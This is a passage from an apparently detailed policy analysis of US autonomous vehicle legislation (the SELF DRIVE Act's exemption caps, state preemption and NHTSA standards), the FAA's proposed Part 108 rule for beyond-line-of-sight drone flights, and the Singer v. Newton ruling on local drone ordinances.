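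That bill would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles in any 12-month period, according to Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site. Exemptions could last up to five years. If NHTSA failed to decide on a complete application within a year, the application would count as approved, according to PolicyRisk, another tracker. NHTSA decided Zoox's petition in less than a year, so it can meet that deadline, but General Motors waited much longer and never got an answer. Automatic approval would stop the agency from blocking a petition by never deciding it. It might also put tens of thousands of cars on the road without the operating conditions that NHTSA negotiated for Zoox's 5,000.

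The SELF DRIVE Act comes closest to raising the cap in its testing clause, which would let NHTSA allow companies to carry paying passengers in noncompliant test vehicles, within limits meant to prevent "de facto deployment." The bill sets no numerical limit, so the agency would decide how large a test could be.

### A ban, a permit and a fine

The preemption clause would void two kinds of state or local law. One is a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" a manufacturer that has developed a safety case from making, selling, importing or introducing into interstate commerce an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one. The other is a law that requires manufacturers to report information about the crashes covered by the federal repository.

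States could still enforce requirements identical to the federal ones. They would also keep their authority over traffic laws, vehicle registration, inspections, congestion management, insurance, general consumer protection and the environment. A separate provision would preserve state laws on dealers, distribution and repair. The list of retained powers doesn't include permits to operate driverless cars.

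If a state banned the sale of driverless cars, the bill would clearly void the ban for any manufacturer with a safety case. But a state is more likely to require a human driver, as New York in effect does, and the clause doesn't list operating a vehicle among the things a state may not prohibit.

A company would answer that putting a robotaxi into service introduces it into commerce, so a ban on driving the car at least partly prohibits that introduction. It could cite *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Management District* (2004), in which the Supreme Court treated limits on which vehicles fleets could buy as a forbidden emission standard. The Court reasoned that a right to sell vehicles means little if nobody may buy them. The state would reply that its rule is a traffic law, the kind of law the bill expressly preserves, and that Congress could easily have added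 "operating" to the clause.

New York seems to have the better argument on the text, particularly since its steering rule is part of its ordinary traffic code. The bill might therefore not open the largest city that robotaxi companies can't enter. A new law aimed only at keeping driverless cars out would be harder to defend. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reported that the bill would preempt state laws on automated vehicles, but the clause is narrower than that.

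Suppose a state requires companies to submit safety data to get a permit. Under the bill, the state could not demand reports on covered crashes, but it could probably still ask for data on mileage, traffic violations, remote assistance stops and blocked ambulances, because these are not information about a covered crash. If it refused a permit to a company that withheld this data, the company would argue that the refusal was a partial prohibition. The state's best response might be to require the same data for vehicle registration, which the bill leaves to the states.

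The Cruise case shows what California could lose under the SELF DRIVE Act. Because the car hit a pedestrian, it would have been a covered crash, and the DMV could not have required Cruise to report it. State agencies would have access to the federal repository, but Cruise would have had 30 days to file its report, and the DMV suspended its permits 22 days after the crash. The DMV would have had to rely on the police, NHTSA, or whatever Cruise chose to disclose. Cruise could also have challenged the suspension as a prohibition barred by the Act, although the state could argue that a false safety case did not meet the law's requirement to have one.

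A traffic fine is the easiest case, because the bill preserves traffic laws and a fine for passing a school bus doesn't prohibit anyone from selling a car. Each state would still decide who pays, because the introduced bill dropped the draft's bracketed sentence making the ADS the legal driver. In Texas and Arizona, the ticket goes to a company. New York would need a new rule, since its law assumes a person is driving.

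### A one-vote margin

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's subcommittee on commerce voted 12 to 11 on February 10, 2026, to send the bill to the full committee. Dingell had written the draft with Latta, but she withdrew her sponsorship and voted no. According to Smart Cities Dive, opponents were concerned about preemption and thought the bill required too little data. Dingell still predicted that Congress would eventually pass a bipartisan law. The full committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, agreed that the bill needed more time.

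The full committee approved the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 votes to 1, but Congress Docket lists no further action on the SELF DRIVE Act. House leaders also left it out of the highway bill. In *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, written in the summer, the Eno Center for Transportation judged that a law on passenger vehicles was unlikely in this Congress. It noted that neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption, and that members had little to gain from a contentious vote before the midterms. The bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it.

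### Four premises for a national law

Supporters usually argue that a car is a national product, that differing state rules make it more expensive, that states lack the expertise to judge an ADS, and that federal standards would protect the public well enough to replace state ones. These claims support different parts of the case for one national law, which depends most on the last claim.

Manufacturers sell cars nationally and owners drive them across state lines, which was the reason for uniform equipment standards in 1966. That reasoning applies well to trucks and to privately owned Level 3 cars, which could start a trip in Ohio and end it in Michigan. It applies less well to robotaxis, because a company chooses each city, maps it and keeps its cars there. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Waymo, Zoox, Uber, Ford and Aurora, represents all these businesses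 (testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), but they don't all need uniformity to the same degree.

Some state rules do raise companies' costs, as the argument for one national law holds, but outright bans have slowed robotaxis much more than paperwork has. The bill would also leave most of the differences between states in place, including 50 traffic codes, registration systems and sets of insurance rules. The savings would come mainly from ending separate crash reports and, perhaps, separate operating permits.

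Some differences also reflect disagreements about policy. The District of Columbia, which requires a driver, held a hearing in July 2026 on a bill that would create permits for driverless service. According to the Eno Center, the bill would tax the miles that driverless cars travel and divide the money between displaced drivers and the transit system. Companies supported the permits but objected to the tax and to a cap on vehicles. The bill's sponsor sees an advantage in learning from cities that went first. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, the District could probably keep the tax and try to defend the cap as congestion management. Uniformity would therefore depend on how a court classified each rule.

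The expertise premise is strongest for engineering questions. Evaluating a hazard analysis or a sensor's failure rate takes specialists, and it would be wasteful for every state to hire them. Texas and Arizona largely accept a company's own statement that its car can obey traffic law. But the bill would not require NHTSA to review a safety case either, so the national law would not guarantee expert review. Dingell (2026) calls for "a fully functioning NHTSA" in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, which is a fair condition to place on this premise.

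Local officials also know things that federal engineers do not. The Austin school district counted illegal passes from its own buses, and San Francisco's firefighters found robotaxis in their way. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) asked NHTSA to take city experience into account. A national law could do this by giving cities a formal way to report problems and requiring NHTSA to respond. The SELF DRIVE Act would let some state and local agencies see crash data but would not require NHTSA to act on their reports.

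### Preemption before a standard

The premise about adequate federal standards is the weakest, because the bill would displace state laws before those standards existed. From the day of enactment, a state could not prohibit the sale of an ADS whose manufacturer had developed a safety case. NHTSA's standard requiring the case would be due nine months later, and its recommendations for performance standards four years later. Preemption would continue even if the agency missed either date.

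Deadlines for NHTSA rules are not very reliable. The bill set a deadline of September 30, 2026 for the agency to finish the data repository rule, but the full committee had still not voted on the bill by then. NHTSA has also delayed its mandate for automatic emergency braking.

Supporters can fairly say that the public would still have some protection in the meantime. Companies would have to develop a safety case from the start, and NHTSA could seek civil penalties from those that didn't. The agency could still investigate defects and press for recalls, and police would still write tickets. A proper safety case would also be a considerable advance on Arizona's two filings.

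But the safety case would be the manufacturer's judgment of its own product. California's permits at least let the state ask for evidence first and stop the cars if something goes wrong. The bill would put those powers in doubt without giving NHTSA equivalent ones. If NHTSA found a safety case unconvincing, it would still have to go through a defect investigation, as it does now.

Industry groups have asked for something closer to a real test. RealClearPolicy's *Securing American Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) described industry proposals that included a core set of behavioral competency tests for ADS and a national store of safety data. The SELF DRIVE Act includes the data store, but it relies on each manufacturer to explain how its vehicle meets the competencies.

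A simple way to avoid the gap is to displace state rules on a given aspect of driving only when NHTSA has a standard for it. The Safety Act's preemption clause already works this way, so a binding FMVSS would displace conflicting state vehicle standards under current law. The Eno Center says that Congress would have to act before federal standards could preempt state law, which is true of voluntary industry standards and state operating permits but not of a binding FMVSS.

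The four premises therefore support a federal driving standard better than they support the bill's preemption clause. Even if all four were true, they would justify only a single national test of how an ADS drives. They would not settle whether a city should have 500 robotaxis or 5,000, or whether their operators should pay for the roads they use.

### Injury suits

The bill would preserve injury suits in nearly the same words as the Safety Act. Compliance with its safety case and reporting rules would not exempt anyone "from liability at common law." Under *Geier*, a suit can still conflict with federal policy despite such a clause, but a conflict would be hard to show here. The manufacturer would have chosen its own design and acceptance criteria, so an injured cyclist who challenged those choices would not be challenging a decision by NHTSA.

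The safety case might even help the cyclist. It would record which hazards the company knew about and how much risk it accepted, and a court could order the company to hand it over. That would give companies a reason to write defensively, which could make the document less useful to engineers and regulators. Congress could limit the document's use in court, as it has done with some accident investigation reports, but the bill doesn't.

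Robotaxi companies can put an arbitration clause in the terms that riders accept in an app, so a passenger with a valid claim might be unable to bring it before a jury. A pedestrian who never used the app would not have agreed to the clause. The bill does not address arbitration, the issue that trial lawyers raised in 2018.

Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, calls the injury industry the biggest obstacle to the spread of safer cars. Lawyers who earn their income from crashes do have a financial interest in the number of crashes, but that doesn't make them wrong about arbitration, and the robotaxi companies have an interest in avoiding juries. Carney's explanation also leaves out the unions, which Bloomberg Government reported were resisting the bill, and the legislators who wanted more data.

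### Competition with China

When NHTSA announced its framework for automated vehicles in April 2025, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the country was "in a race with China to out-innovate," according to Transportation Today's *NHTSA unveils automated vehicle framework*. The carmakers' trade association made a similar point at the January hearing. The argument is that differing state laws slow American companies while Chinese companies gain experience and customers.

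Dingell agreed about the competition, telling the subcommittee that China pulled further ahead with every day of delay. But she also said that without strong oversight, foreign competitors and bad actors would exploit gaps in regulation, and she then voted against the bill. Competition with China is a reason for Congress to act soon, but it doesn't settle whether a law should override the states or how much evidence it should require.

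The argument also depends on where the competition takes place. On December 3, 2026, Dingell, Representative John Moolenaar, and Senators Bernie Moreno and Elissa Slotkin announced an agreement to ban Chinese vehicles from the United States, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act also includes a ban on importing vehicles from manufacturers "controlled by a foreign adversary," according to Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*.

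If such a ban became law, American robotaxi companies would compete with Chinese cars only abroad, where California's permits don't apply. A large home market would still help them by providing revenue and driving experience. A safety record that foreign regulators trusted would also help, but a weak federal standard would not help them build one.

### What NHTSA can do without Congress

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary program that would have let companies apply for federal oversight. Participants would have accepted independent assessments of their safety cases and safety management, and given NHTSA more data, in return for a new route to exemptions. That route offered little to a company like Waymo, whose cars need no exemption. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026.

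Less than four weeks later, in a July 22 letter quoted by Fischer, Duffy asked Congress for another voluntary program, a pilot "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws." Preemption would give companies the reason to join that AV STEP lacked. NHTSA could not offer preemption alone, because a voluntary program is not a safety standard. Duffy also asked for higher deployment caps and for mandatory safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks. The SELF DRIVE Act contains neither, although the January draft mentioned safety management as an option.

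The standard on driving competence is the more important project, and it needs no new law. The U.S. Department of Transportation promised "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency" in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. On July 30, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to develop performance standards. According to the Eno Center, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety responded that an industry consortium should not replace a binding federal rule.

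The schedule looks tight. The partnership is due to run until about July 2029, six months after Morrison hopes to finish the federal standard. NHTSA could use early results, but it would still have to publish a request for comment, then a proposed rule and a final rule, and the final rule would normally give manufacturers time to comply. A 2025 executive order also requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulatory one. That may be a smaller obstacle than it sounds, since Covington counted 14 final rules on a single day in June that removed obsolete text from the vehicle standards and related regulations.

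The hardest part will be turning "competence" into an objective test. In a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished, Morrison said he wanted manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle passes. A fixed test gives that certainty, but a company can train its software to pass it. If NHTSA varied the position of the bus, the light and the behavior of the children, the test would be a better measure of ordinary driving but harder to repeat exactly. The agency might have to publish the range of conditions and choose each test's conditions from that range.

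The department's national strategy, released on September 3, 2026, is a plan for such work and has no legal force. It replaces federal policy statements going back to 2016. Fischer (2026) reports in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy keeps the existing division of authority between NHTSA and the states. According to the strategy, their roles increasingly overlap because a driverless car's traffic violation may also be evidence of a safety defect. The strategy previews new voluntary guidance on remote operations, software updates and emergency crews. Under current law, companies could ignore that guidance without penalty unless their cars also had a defect.

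One item in the strategy would make different state rules easier for companies to follow without overriding any of them. The department is working to put traffic rules into a format that software can read, so that a company entering a new state could load the state's speed limits and school bus rules from an official source instead of having engineers interpret the statutes. This would not affect New York's ban, but it would help with much of the variation that the SELF DRIVE Act would leave in place.

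## Part 108: the federal rule for drones flying out of sight

The FAA alone decides who may fly a drone, in what aircraft and where, so drone companies do not face the mix of state safety rules that robotaxi companies complain about. Their main obstacle has been the FAA's own rules. Part 107, the general rule for small drones, requires the operator to keep the drone in sight, and a company that wants to fly farther must ask the agency for special permission. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow routine flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The final version was still under White House review on December 3, 2026, four days before Congress's deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

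### One pilot for each drone

Part 107 covers drones that weigh less than 55 pounds and suits a photographer or a roof inspector. The operator must be able to see where the drone is and which way it is heading, must watch for other aircraft, and must yield to all of them. Nobody may fly more than one drone at a time.

A delivery network can't work when each drone needs its own pilot to keep it in sight. If a person can follow a small drone by eye for about half a mile, one launch site serves less than one square mile. With a range of five miles, it would serve almost 80. A company with 60 drones in the air would also need 60 pilots, even if software did all the flying.

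The FAA may waive both limits for an applicant who shows that the flights would be safe. A BVLOS applicant must explain, among other things, how the drone will detect and avoid other aircraft. No common standard exists for detect-and-avoid equipment, so FAA staff have to judge each application individually, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

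Part 107 lets a company carry other people's goods for pay within the operator's sight, but it does not let the FAA waive the line-of-sight rule for such deliveries. To deliver beyond the operator's sight, companies such as Wing and Zipline have had to become air carriers under Part 135, which the FAA wrote for charter and commuter airlines. The agency must investigate each applicant and find that it is properly equipped and able to operate safely. The companies also need exemptions from rules written for aircraft with a crew on board, and the FAA treats its approval of their flights as a federal action that requires environmental review. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone operators with Part 135 certificates.

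### More waivers, and faster ones

The number of waivers has grown quickly. The FAA had issued 190 BVLOS waivers by October 2024, according to DRONELIFE's report on an audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general. By December 2025, the GAO counted more than 1,000, held by companies, public safety organizations and individuals.

Police and fire departments probably account for much of that increase. In April 2025 they began applying for a standard BVLOS waiver under Part 91, the FAA's general flight rules, and the agency approved several of the first applications within two to three days. DroneXL (2026) found that about 87 percent of applicants chose the simpler version, which keeps the drone at or below 200 feet or close above rooftops and other obstructions, where crewed aircraft rarely fly. The other 13 percent had detection equipment acceptable to the FAA and could fly up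 to 400 feet. Both kinds of approval last four years.

Commercial applicants have had a slower route, and the FAA has advised them to allow 90 days for a Part 107 waiver. The agency approved 809 Part 107 waivers of all kinds in 2024, up from about 227 the year before, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. The FAA has since begun using artificial intelligence to help process them. There is also a newer route under section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. For this, the FAA asks for eight items, including an operations manual, a maintenance manual, a flight history and a safety risk analysis, and may send back an incomplete request.

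*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the industry association AUVSI, described the result as a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" that limited companies' ability to grow. That complaint is fair for delivery companies, but case-by-case permission need not be slow. The FAA could decide police waiver applications in days because it had settled the conditions beforehand. Part 108 would similarly settle conditions in advance for a wider range of flights.

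Some of the evidence for the new rule comes from BEYOND, a program begun in October 2020 in which the FAA works with state, local and tribal governments and companies on difficult drone operations. Participants in its first phase logged more than 70,000 flights, over 48,000 of them beyond the operator's sight, according to the Department of Transportation. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* reports that the inspector general found that the waiver process improved during the program but that the FAA could set better goals and collect better data. It also says that approvals for BVLOS operations rose from 1,229 in 2020 to nearly 27,000 in 2023. Those figures are far larger than the number of waivers, so they probably count individual flights.

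The first phase ended in 2025. A second phase will study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The FAA therefore expects hard problems to remain after it issues Part 108.

### A delivery over a suburb

Suppose a company wants to deliver medicine in a suburb outside the controlled airspace around major airports. It has 60 drones, each weighing 40 pounds with its package, and the customer lives three miles from the launch site. Today the company would need a Part 135 certificate, but under the August 2025 proposal it could use a permit instead.

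The proposal has two kinds of authorization, permits and certificates. Permits are for lower-risk operations, and the FAA expects to issue them promptly. The eight types of permit include package delivery, aerial surveying, agriculture and recreation. Certificates are for operations made riskier by the drone's size, weight or speed or by the number of drones in the fleet. A certificate applicant would go through a more thorough review and need a training program and a safety management system.

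A delivery permit would cover up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds each, according to Supply Chain Dive. The medicine company is well within those limits. An agricultural permit would allow heavier aircraft but a smaller fleet. No drone under Part 108 could weigh more than 1,320 pounds.

The suburb also has to fall within the permit's limits on population density. The FAA would sort the ground into five categories, with stricter conditions where more people live or work. Delivery permits would allow flights over areas up to Category 3, and the agency expects their holders to make most deliveries in "housing developments and areas with single-family homes." Category 5 covers places within half a mile of a map cell containing at least 2,500 people, according to the International Cessna 120-140 Association. The cells come from LandScan USA, a population map with squares of about two acres. A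 cluster of office towers could hold 2,500 people in that space, far more than a block of houses could.

The company would submit the boundaries of its delivery area, its launch sites and the approximate number of daily flights to the FAA for approval. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* notes that the company would also have to control access to the launch sites. The drone could fly no higher than 400 feet and no faster than 87 knots (100 miles per hour), the same speed limit as under Part 107. At 60 miles per hour, it would reach the customer in three minutes.

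Under Part 107, the remote pilot is responsible for each flight and can lose a certificate over a serious mistake. Under Part 108, the company would hold the permit and appoint an operations supervisor responsible for safety, compliance and training. Flight coordinators would oversee individual flights, with no individual pilot responsible for them. Neither job would require an FAA pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

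This is a cleaner solution than declaring software to be the driver, as Texas and Arizona did for cars, because the FAA would assign duties to the company that runs the fleet. However, the proposal does not set how many drones one coordinator may oversee. FLYING reported that the agency would evaluate proposals for flying several drones at once on a case-by-case basis. A coordinator's workload could be light on an ordinary evening but much too heavy if a storm forced 60 drones to turn back together. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar overload during the San Francisco blackout.

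Under Part 108, a manufacturer would test its drone and declare that it met technical standards written by an industry body and accepted by the FAA. The FAA would also have to accept the declaration before the drone could fly under the rule, which goes further than self-certification for cars. The drone would not need the type certificate that the FAA issues for an airliner after a long review of the design. The standards would cover how the drone flies and what it does when it loses its radio link, while the federal vehicle standards still leave out automated driving.

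How much protection this gives depends on standards that industry would largely write. The FAA could reject a weak standard, but it would be under pressure to accept something, because no company could use Part 108 until the FAA had accepted a standard.

Before takeoff, the medicine company would send its route and timing to a traffic-management service. If another company's drone was due to cross the same street at the same height and time, one drone would have to wait or change course. During the flight, the service would check that the drone kept to its plan. The FAA would certify these services under another new rule, Part 146. Companies near Dallas have tested such services during real deliveries, and the FAA concluded in its proposal that industry could effectively govern many parts of the system itself.

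The Transportation Security Administration would run background checks on people in key jobs. The company would also need policies to keep intruders out of its buildings and networks and to respond to cyberattacks. These requirements matter more for a fleet than for a single drone, because someone who broke into the control system could reach every aircraft at once.

The company would need a certificate if it grew to 150 drones or delivered downtown. Its downtown drones would also need a way to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. The proposal bans flights over large open-air gatherings, so the company could not fly over an outdoor concert or a football game.

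### Who gives way

Traffic-management services would keep drones away from one another, but not from helicopters and small planes. The FAA relies mainly on a radio system called ADS-B to keep drones away from those aircraft. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its position, altitude and speed at least once a second, so a drone company with a receiver can steer its drones away.

The FAA requires ADS-B Out in the busiest airspace but not in most low-altitude airspace elsewhere. Many crop dusters, gliders and balloons fly without it, as do some helicopters. Part 107 requires drones to yield to all other aircraft, including those that don't broadcast. Part 108 would give drones the right of way over many crewed aircraft that don't broadcast.

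FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four situations in which the drone would still yield:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting through ADS-B Out or another device that the FAA has approved.
- The encounter takes place in Class B or Class C airspace, which surrounds busy airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
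- The encounter takes place over a Category 5 area.

In all other cases, the crewed aircraft would have to yield. The table applies this to six encounters outside Class B and C airspace.

| Crewed aircraft | Broadcasting? | Who would yield? |
|---|---|---|
| Small plane crossing a suburb | Yes | Drone |
| Crop duster spraying a field | No | Crop duster |
| Police helicopter over a suburb on a sensitive mission | No | Helicopter |
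| Helicopter landing at a hospital heliport | No | Drone |
| Helicopter landing beside a highway crash | No | Helicopter |
| Small plane over a Category 5 downtown | No | Drone |

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right of way. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) said many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft." The association's members spray crops from planes that spend much of their time at the heights where drones would fly.

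The pilots' main objection is that they can't yield to something they can't see. FAA guidance allows about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognize the danger and change course. In that time, a crop duster flying at 140 miles per hour and a drone coming toward it at 60 would close about 3,700 feet. At that distance, a drone with a five-foot wingspan would look about as wide as a one-millimeter mark held at arm's length, and the pilot would have to spot it while watching for power lines.

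The pilot would have little electronic help detecting drones. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B Out because large numbers of them could overload the frequencies. Drones do broadcast a signal called Remote ID, which lets police find out who is flying them, but the agency did not design it for avoiding collisions. A researcher told the GAO that the signal's range varies widely among devices, even those that meet FAA standards.

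Avoiding drones is even harder for hang glider pilots. Their association told the FAA in 2022 that they could not give way to drones, which are hard to see and can be much faster and more maneuverable than a hang glider.

Drone operators reply that crewed aircraft should broadcast their positions. A receiver can pick up an ADS-B signal from a few miles away, and at the closing speed in the crop duster example, three miles gives the drone 54 seconds to move. The alternatives are less reliable. According to people the GAO interviewed, cameras can confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind and highway traffic, and ground radars often have a short range and are hard to move. Extra sensors also make a drone heavier, so it does more damage if it hits a plane. Some commenters told the FAA that mandatory broadcasting at low altitude was the only workable way to reduce the risk.

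Some pilots do not want to broadcast their position because others could track them. One pilots' group told the GAO that its members feared police or the FAA would use the signals to enforce noise ordinances. Federal law already bars the FAA from opening a noncriminal investigation based solely on ADS-B data, but the agency may use the data in an investigation that began for another reason. Other pilots cannot power a standard transmitter because their aircraft have no electrical system.

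A cheap portable transmitter would solve much of this, and both sides generally like the idea, but pilots can't yet buy one that the FAA has approved for this purpose. Some years ago, the agency wrote standards for a simpler beacon, intended for gliders and similar aircraft. No manufacturer had produced one when the GAO did its work, partly because of the development cost. When the FAA tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024, the signal weakened depending on the device's position and angle in the cockpit and on the aircraft's structure.

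Drone operators have the better argument about technology, because if a glider can carry an inexpensive transmitter that every drone can detect, that is probably safer than relying on thousands of drones to find the glider by camera. But the proposed rule would take away pilots' right of way before they could buy the device that would preserve it, so pilots have the better argument about the rule itself. The SELF DRIVE Act's preemption clause has a similar timing problem.

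Changing the right of way would not by itself prevent a collision. Outside Class B and C airspace and Category 5 areas, the proposal would not require drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. If a drone failed to detect such a plane and the pilot failed to see the drone, the right-of-way rule would mainly determine who was at fault.

The danger is smaller over the medicine company's suburb than over farmland. In built-up areas, planes must generally stay at least 1,000 feet above nearby obstacles except during takeoff and landing, which keeps them well above a drone at 300 feet. Helicopters may fly lower. Within 30 nautical miles of the country's busiest airports, most crewed aircraft must already broadcast their position at any altitude, so they would keep the right of way over much of the suburban area around a city such as Dallas.

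### What the GAO found

For its February 2026 report on drone collision avoidance, the GAO interviewed officials, drone companies, pilots' groups and researchers. It found that most BVLOS waivers rely on ADS-B to detect other aircraft, but Transportation Department officials told the GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid collisions. ADS-B can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, and it depends on GPS, which an attacker can jam or spoof. Pilots' groups favored pairing it with a second method, such as a camera or radar, which would also provide a backup if one system failed.

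In the long term, the FAA plans for all aircraft, including drones, to share their positions electronically, with the first parts of the system in use by about 2035. The agency told the GAO that this would require new technology for two-way communication, because drones can receive ADS-B signals but generally can't send them. The GAO found that the FAA had not worked out who would develop that technology or what steps were needed. The relevant FAA schedule ran to 2030 but had no milestones after 2026. FAA officials said they had put their limited resources into the BVLOS rule and the waivers instead.

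The GAO recommended that the FAA set out specific actions, roles, costs and milestones, and the Transportation Department agreed. Part 108 would increase the number of drones in shared airspace well before the FAA has the system it considers necessary for long-term safety, though this doesn't mean the rule should wait until 2035.

Midair collisions between drones and crewed aircraft have been rare so far. The National Transportation Safety Board told the GAO that it had investigated 37 drone incidents in the United States since 2006, five of which were such collisions. This record is weak evidence about the safety of large fleets that fly out of sight and often have the right of way, because most past flights stayed within the operator's sight and had to yield to all other aircraft.

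The FAA recognized the difficulty before it proposed the rule. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without broadcasting equipment yield to drones at low altitude. FAA officials told the GAO that this did not account for aircraft that lack ADS-B or for police and military aircraft that may lawfully switch it off, and that those aircraft's ability to give way was a problem. The agency's exceptions for airports, heliports and dense areas narrow the problem but do not help crop dusters or police helicopters over suburbs.

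### Four deadlines

Congress and the White House have both tried to hurry the FAA. The 2024 Act gave it four months to propose a rule and 16 months after publishing the proposal to issue a final rule. The FAA had missed the first deadline when a June 2025 executive order set a new one for the proposal and a tighter one for the final rule.

| Deadline | What the FAA had to issue | Source | Result |
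|---|---|---|---|
| September 16, 2024 | Proposed rule | 2024 Act | Missed by almost 11 months |
| July 6, 2025 | Proposed rule | Executive order | Missed by about a month |
| February 1, 2026 | Final rule | Executive order | Missed |
| December 7, 2026 | Final rule | 2024 Act | Still under review on December 3 |

The FAA published its proposal on August 7, 2025, and took comments until October 6. On January 28, 2026, four days before the executive order's deadline for a final rule, it reopened the comment period for another 14 days. Reopening comments made the deadline impossible to meet, but the right-of-way dispute gave the agency good reason to ask for more information.

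The FAA asked mostly about portable transmitters: which devices were already available, how soon manufacturers could supply others, whether the devices could keep a pilot anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot when they stopped working. It did not ask whether to drop the right-of-way change.

The FAA had earlier considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost. The new questions suggest that it wanted a cheaper way to get most low-flying aircraft to broadcast. Its 2026 strategy report also calls for moving away from airspace that "accommodates the least equipped users." The final rule could still differ from the proposal, since many commenters opposed the right-of-way change and the FAA has to respond to their main objections.

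The rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on July 10, 2026. That office reviews major regulations before agencies issue them, and normally has 90 days to do so. By December 3, it had held the rule for 146 days.

If the FAA misses the December 7 deadline, the proposal will not take effect automatically. Companies could ask a court to order the agency to act, but a lawsuit might well take longer than the rest of the review. In the meantime, the FAA will keep deciding applications for waivers and exemptions.

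Even after publication, the medicine company would have to wait for the FAA to accept technical standards and manufacturers' declarations, certify traffic-management services and process the first permits. The FAA has said that package deliveries will stay under Part 135 until it has issued the final rule and completed "prerequisite tasks." Until then, the company would need an air carrier certificate for its three-mile medicine deliveries.

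## Singer v. Newton and local control of drones

The FAA controls the airspace, which leaves city councils little say over drones, but residents who dislike drones over their homes usually complain to city hall. Newton, Massachusetts, a suburb of Boston, passed a drone ordinance in December 2016. In September 2017, federal district judge William Young struck down four of its provisions in *Singer v. City of Newton*. A federal appeals court was later more favorable to a Texas drone law, so cities can't be sure how much they may regulate.

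### Newton's ordinance

Newton's council mainly wanted to protect residents' privacy. Its ordinance covered drones under 55 pounds and set a $50 fine for anyone who broke the rules again after a warning. Michael Singer, a Newton resident with an FAA drone certificate, sued the city over four provisions:

- Owners had to register every drone with the city clerk, for a fee of $10 according to sUAS News' *Breaking* (2017).
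- Nobody could fly below 400 feet over private property without the owner's express permission.
- Nobody could fly over city property, at any height, without the city's permission.
- Nobody could fly a drone beyond the operator's line of sight.

Singer argued that federal law occupied the whole field. Newton replied that the FAA had invited cities to legislate, since the agency had written in 2016 that state or local law might best address some aspects of drone use, such as privacy. Young rejected field preemption because the FAA expected some local regulation. But the FAA had not approved any particular local rule, so he tested each provision for conflict with federal law.

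The registration rule failed because the FAA had declared in a 2015 fact sheet that no city could add its own registration requirement without the agency's approval, which Newton never sought. Newton pointed out that federal registration had a gap, because an appeals court had recently ruled that the FAA could not make hobbyists register model aircraft. Young did not decide whether a city could fill that gap, since Newton's rule covered all drones.

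Young considered the two permission rules together. The FAA generally keeps small drones below 400 feet, and Newton required the landowner's consent below that height. To fly one mile over a row of lots 100 feet wide, an operator would have needed permission from about 53 owners. Young called the combined effect "an essential ban on drone use" and found that it defeated Congress's instruction to bring drones into the national airspace. The rule for city property also failed on its own because it had no upper limit and reached the airspace that airplanes use.

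Newton's line-of-sight rule resembled one in Part 107, but the FAA can waive its rule and Newton's ordinance had no waiver. A pilot with federal permission to fly beyond line of sight would still have broken city law. On this point Young also cited decisions holding that federal law occupies the field of aviation safety, which seems inconsistent with his rejection of field preemption. The two are consistent if the federal field covers the safety of flight but not everything else about drones, which is roughly the position the FAA took in its 2023 fact sheet.

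The rest of the ordinance, including its bans on surveillance and on interfering with crewed aircraft, stayed in effect because Singer had not challenged it. Young added that Newton could redraft the provisions he had struck down. The city appealed instead. The appeals court opened the case on October 26, 2017, and closed it on December 7, according to the court records site PacerMonitor (2017). Six weeks is too short for a full appeal, so the court probably never ruled on the merits. Courts outside Massachusetts do not have to follow Young's decision, according to Rupprecht Law, a drone lawyer's site.

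The registration ruling is the part most open to doubt. The FAA's 2023 fact sheet says that "ministerial" registration requirements, those that do not regulate safety or the use of airspace, are probably valid. In 2019 the Supreme Court also narrowed the kind of deference that Young had given the earlier fact sheet. A court might now uphold a requirement to file a simple form at the clerk's office.

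### How high a landowner's rights reach

The Daily Journal's *Local drone law preempted in first of its kind ruling* pointed out that Young did not decide how far down the national airspace extends. The Supreme Court came closest to answering that question in *United States v. Causby* (1946).

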